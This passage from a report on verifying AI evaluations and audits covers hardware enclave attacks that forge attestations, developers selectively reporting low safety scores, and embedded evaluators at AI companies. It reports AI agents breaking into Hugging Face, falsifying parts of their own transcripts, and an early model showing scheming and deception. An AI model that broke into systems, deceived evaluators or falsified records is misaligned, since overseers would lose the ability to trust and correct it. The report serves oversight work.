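For a benchmark, the evaluator could put the model in a separate attested enclave and let the agent's enclave connect only to that one. Web pages are harder to handle. The evaluator could store copies inside the enclave or use an allow-list, but a developer that controls a listed site could use it to pass hints to the agent. This makes enclaves better suited to closed question-and-answer tests than to long tasks on the open internet.

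Jin and colleagues' agent and guardrails took 25% to 38% longer to run in the enclave, mainly because of encryption and the extra software that relays messages. The enclave machine cost only 19 cents an hour, but that was 18.5 times as much as the cheapest machine that could run the agent outside an enclave.

### Physical attacks

Two attacks published in 2025 made it much cheaper to defeat enclaves. For one of them, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a module for less than 50 euros that sits between the processor and the memory and extracts secrets from protected servers. The module behaves normally while the machine checks its memory at start-up. The attacker then flips a switch, and the module redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type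 of memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked servers that use the newer DDR5 memory. Their second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas an earlier estimate for such a set-up was $170,000. The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data, but can tell when the processor fetches the same value again.

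This let the researchers steal a signing key. To sign a statement, the processor repeatedly looks up numbers in a table, and which numbers it looks up depends on the secret key. By matching each encrypted number to its place in the table, the researchers worked out the key piece by piece. They did this on an Intel machine that the manufacturer's own checks rated as fully up to date.

With the stolen key, they could sign an attestation for any program, even one that had never run in an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running their work without protection, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. This defeated every application that relied on dstack, the software behind *Cove*'s prototype. In the 500-question example, a developer could use the same method to sign a made-up result of "500 correct".

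The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that its enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks, and SC Media reports that Intel does not plan a fix either. Intel told the researchers that a software update could not change how its current chips encrypt memory. The company had adopted the weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, and large AI models need that space.

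Some services now require evidence that a chip is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific chips on an approved list. This helps protect against physical tampering by outsiders, but the verifier then has to trust the data centre's operator.

| Who runs the machine | What they could gain from a physical attack |
|---|---|
| The developer | The questions, and the ability to forge a score |
| The evaluator | The weights |
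| An independent cloud company | Both, but neither party could do it without help from someone at the company |

Google's pilot belongs in the first row because the same company owns the model's developer and the cloud. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the machine, and Google would have risked a great deal by forging a result for a small model. Still, the same test on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

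Enclaves are much better at stopping people who can't reach the hardware. They prevent a developer from accidentally testing the wrong version, a reseller from swapping the model, and a cloud administrator from editing the answers, even if the administrator fully controls the machine's other software. However, researchers regularly find ways to extract secrets from enclaves with software alone. Manufacturers can usually patch these flaws, so a verifier should reject attestations from chips that lack the latest updates.

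No patch would protect against a dishonest manufacturer. Anyone who controls its master keys can certify a false attestation without owning a chip. A government might be able to demand this, so Gloria Z doubts that countries checking one another's compliance with a treaty would accept chips from only one side. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. An attacker would then have to defeat all of them to forge the score, though defeating any one would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

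## Outside audits of safety results

A developer normally benefits from a high score, but on a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, it benefits from a low one, because a high score may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. The four claims about provenance still matter, but instead of secretly helping the system, a developer might withhold tools, set a short time limit, or leave out the runs in which the system did well.

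Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 15 of 100 dangerous tasks, and its new model has an independent 20% chance of completing each one. A single run scores below 15 about 8% of the time. If the company runs the test ten times and reports the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 15 rises to about 57%.

The number of attempts at each task also matters. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will usually fail a single try, but an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

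The public usually can't repeat these tests. Evaluators keep many of the questions secret because the questions themselves are dangerous, and the public product's safeguards block similar questions. Developers also often test a "helpful-only" version that they have trained not to refuse requests and do not release.

### The version tested and the version released

Outside testing often takes weeks, so developers may give testers a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before training has finished. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors of o3 early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

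The model tested can perform very differently from the one released. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, which scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 53% at its medium setting, and OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model. A test for dangerous abilities run on the stronger preview would have overstated the released model's risk. Testing a weaker model than the one released is more dangerous because it could miss risks in the released model.

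Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gives an example involving a safety result. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found so much scheming and deception in an early version of the model that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problem. Apollo had tested a version that customers never used, so its finding could not confirm that the fix had worked.

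Safeguards can differ even when the weights are the same. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol is dated July 9, 2026. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. To apply such a result to another setting, a reader also needs to know which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how much reasoning it could do.

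On July 8, OpenAI started the experiments in which agents running on Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Forlini reports that OpenAI allowed some of the agents far more reasoning than its products offer and did not apply the same safeguards. The original card came out too early to describe what the agents did over the next few days. OpenAI's August report left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much the instructions contributed.

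Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An evaluator has to be inside the company to check those procedures.

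### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, had brief access to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, without payment, to study the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and let them query its models at unusually high rates.

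The investigation covered June 26 to July 13 and focused mostly on the last week. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they noted in the text. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

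These limits were too narrow for an audit of the company. Forlini reports that the activities leading up to the breach began in May, so the investigators could not establish whether OpenAI had missed two months of warnings. They acknowledged this, and their access was good enough to investigate how the agents had behaved, which was their aim. They still had to be careful with the records because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

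### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the team's six members received company equipment and workspace.

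Dmytro Syzov (2026) quotes the terms on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

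METR had been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

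METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusion depends on redacted evidence that they can't weigh themselves.

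METR also says that Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information in this assessment, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. The work began two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. A report's own redaction statement is a better guide to its limits than the company's general policy.

METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how this access is useful. It compares METR's own judgement with a report Anthropic published in August. The public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one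 of the company's indicators.

The public sentence may have been true, but it gave readers more confidence than Anthropic had. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No test of the public model could have revealed the difference between the two versions of the report.

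Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. This is a serious weakness, although METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold.

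Financial conflicts of interest could become a greater problem as the work expands. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. A firm with that much at stake has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

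### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the evaluation, these include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

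Each assessor has its own scope, which makes the arrangement quite different from Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, after redaction |
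| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Analysis of model internals with Goodfire's own software | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

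Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each staff member and pays for the computing, but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

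The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a significant gap because one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce saw similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report.

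Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. (OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it doesn't involve secure hardware.) If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

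NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

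OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A narrow scope does let an assessor with six weeks examine one question properly. But the company chose the questions, and an assessor who can't read ordinary internal messages is unlikely to discover that a different question mattered more.

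### How much honesty an audit assumes

The grading scheme for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, has four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What it assumes about the developer | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its statements are broadly honest | A few weeks of tests, and documents that the company supplies |
| 2 | It may be careless or selective | Months of work with internal records and interviews, which auditors compare with the company's statements |
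| 3 | Some people there may try to mislead the auditors | Deep, continuing access, so that a false record would have to agree with many others |
| 4 | It may organise a determined deception | Continuous verification that still works if the company tries to defeat it |

The paper recommends that all developers of the most capable models start at the first level, and that the leading developers aim for the second in the near term. The higher levels need methods that do not fully exist yet. Attested audits on secure hardware could meet part of this need.

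METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to the second level on the one question they addressed. The six-day visit to OpenAI and an earlier METR pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were nearer the first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a single month, although all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. None of these audits could have ruled out a second set of records.

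An auditor also needs a specific claim to check. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Good results on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each evaluation around specific claims by the developer. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, but confirming it is much harder because the auditor would need complete records of internal use and a reliable way to recognise subversion in them.

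### What the law requires

Most of this access is voluntary, but two sets of rules now require some of the underlying records. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the tests. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules.

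| | EU code of practice | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The developer describes each version it offers or uses, and how their safeguards and risks differ | The developer publishes a report with each new or substantially changed model, but the tested checkpoint need not be the released one |
| Records | The developer keeps documentation for at least ten years and gives regulators random samples of test inputs and outputs | If the developer redacts a published document, it keeps the full text for five years and describes the reason where it can |
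| Outside evaluation | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | Not required, but a large developer reports how far outsiders were involved |

The European rules are more useful for checking where outputs came from. Under the code, a developer's report to regulators includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and regulators can ask for more. It is harder to mislead regulators with random samples than with chosen examples, provided the developer actually draws them at random. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

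Outsiders benefit less, because the full reports go to the regulators. California requires developers to publish a summary, but they decide what it contains. Neither set of rules gives outside evaluators a general right to inspect all of a company's test runs, so a developer could pick a low score from ten runs and still meet the reporting requirements.

### Interviews, records and whistleblowers

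A company's employees may know about runs that no technical check can reveal. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer might remember that an earlier test went badly, that somebody shortened the time limit afterwards, or that a safeguard was off for a week. An auditor can then look for the job records, messages and meeting notes that should exist if the engineer is right. Employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so their accounts need checking, but the records may mean little until somebody explains them.

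Employees will speak freely only if they feel safe. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation, provides an anonymous phone line and recognises the right to report to government agencies. METR and Apollo are not government agencies, so an employee who tells them something outside the agreed channels can't rely on that right. California's act protects employees working on the most serious risks when they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't create a similar right to tell an outside evaluator.

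In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the firings as evidence against self-policing. The public record doesn't show who was right, but other employees could reasonably conclude that talking to evaluators is risky.

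Legal liability gives companies a reason to be truthful even when no auditor is checking. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for the largest AI companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, including for giving it misleading information.

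Unlike embedded evaluators, courts can also compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. The internal message about Nate's automation rate became public this way, but only after investors had lost their money. A safety case may never reach court unless somebody suspects that the published result is false.
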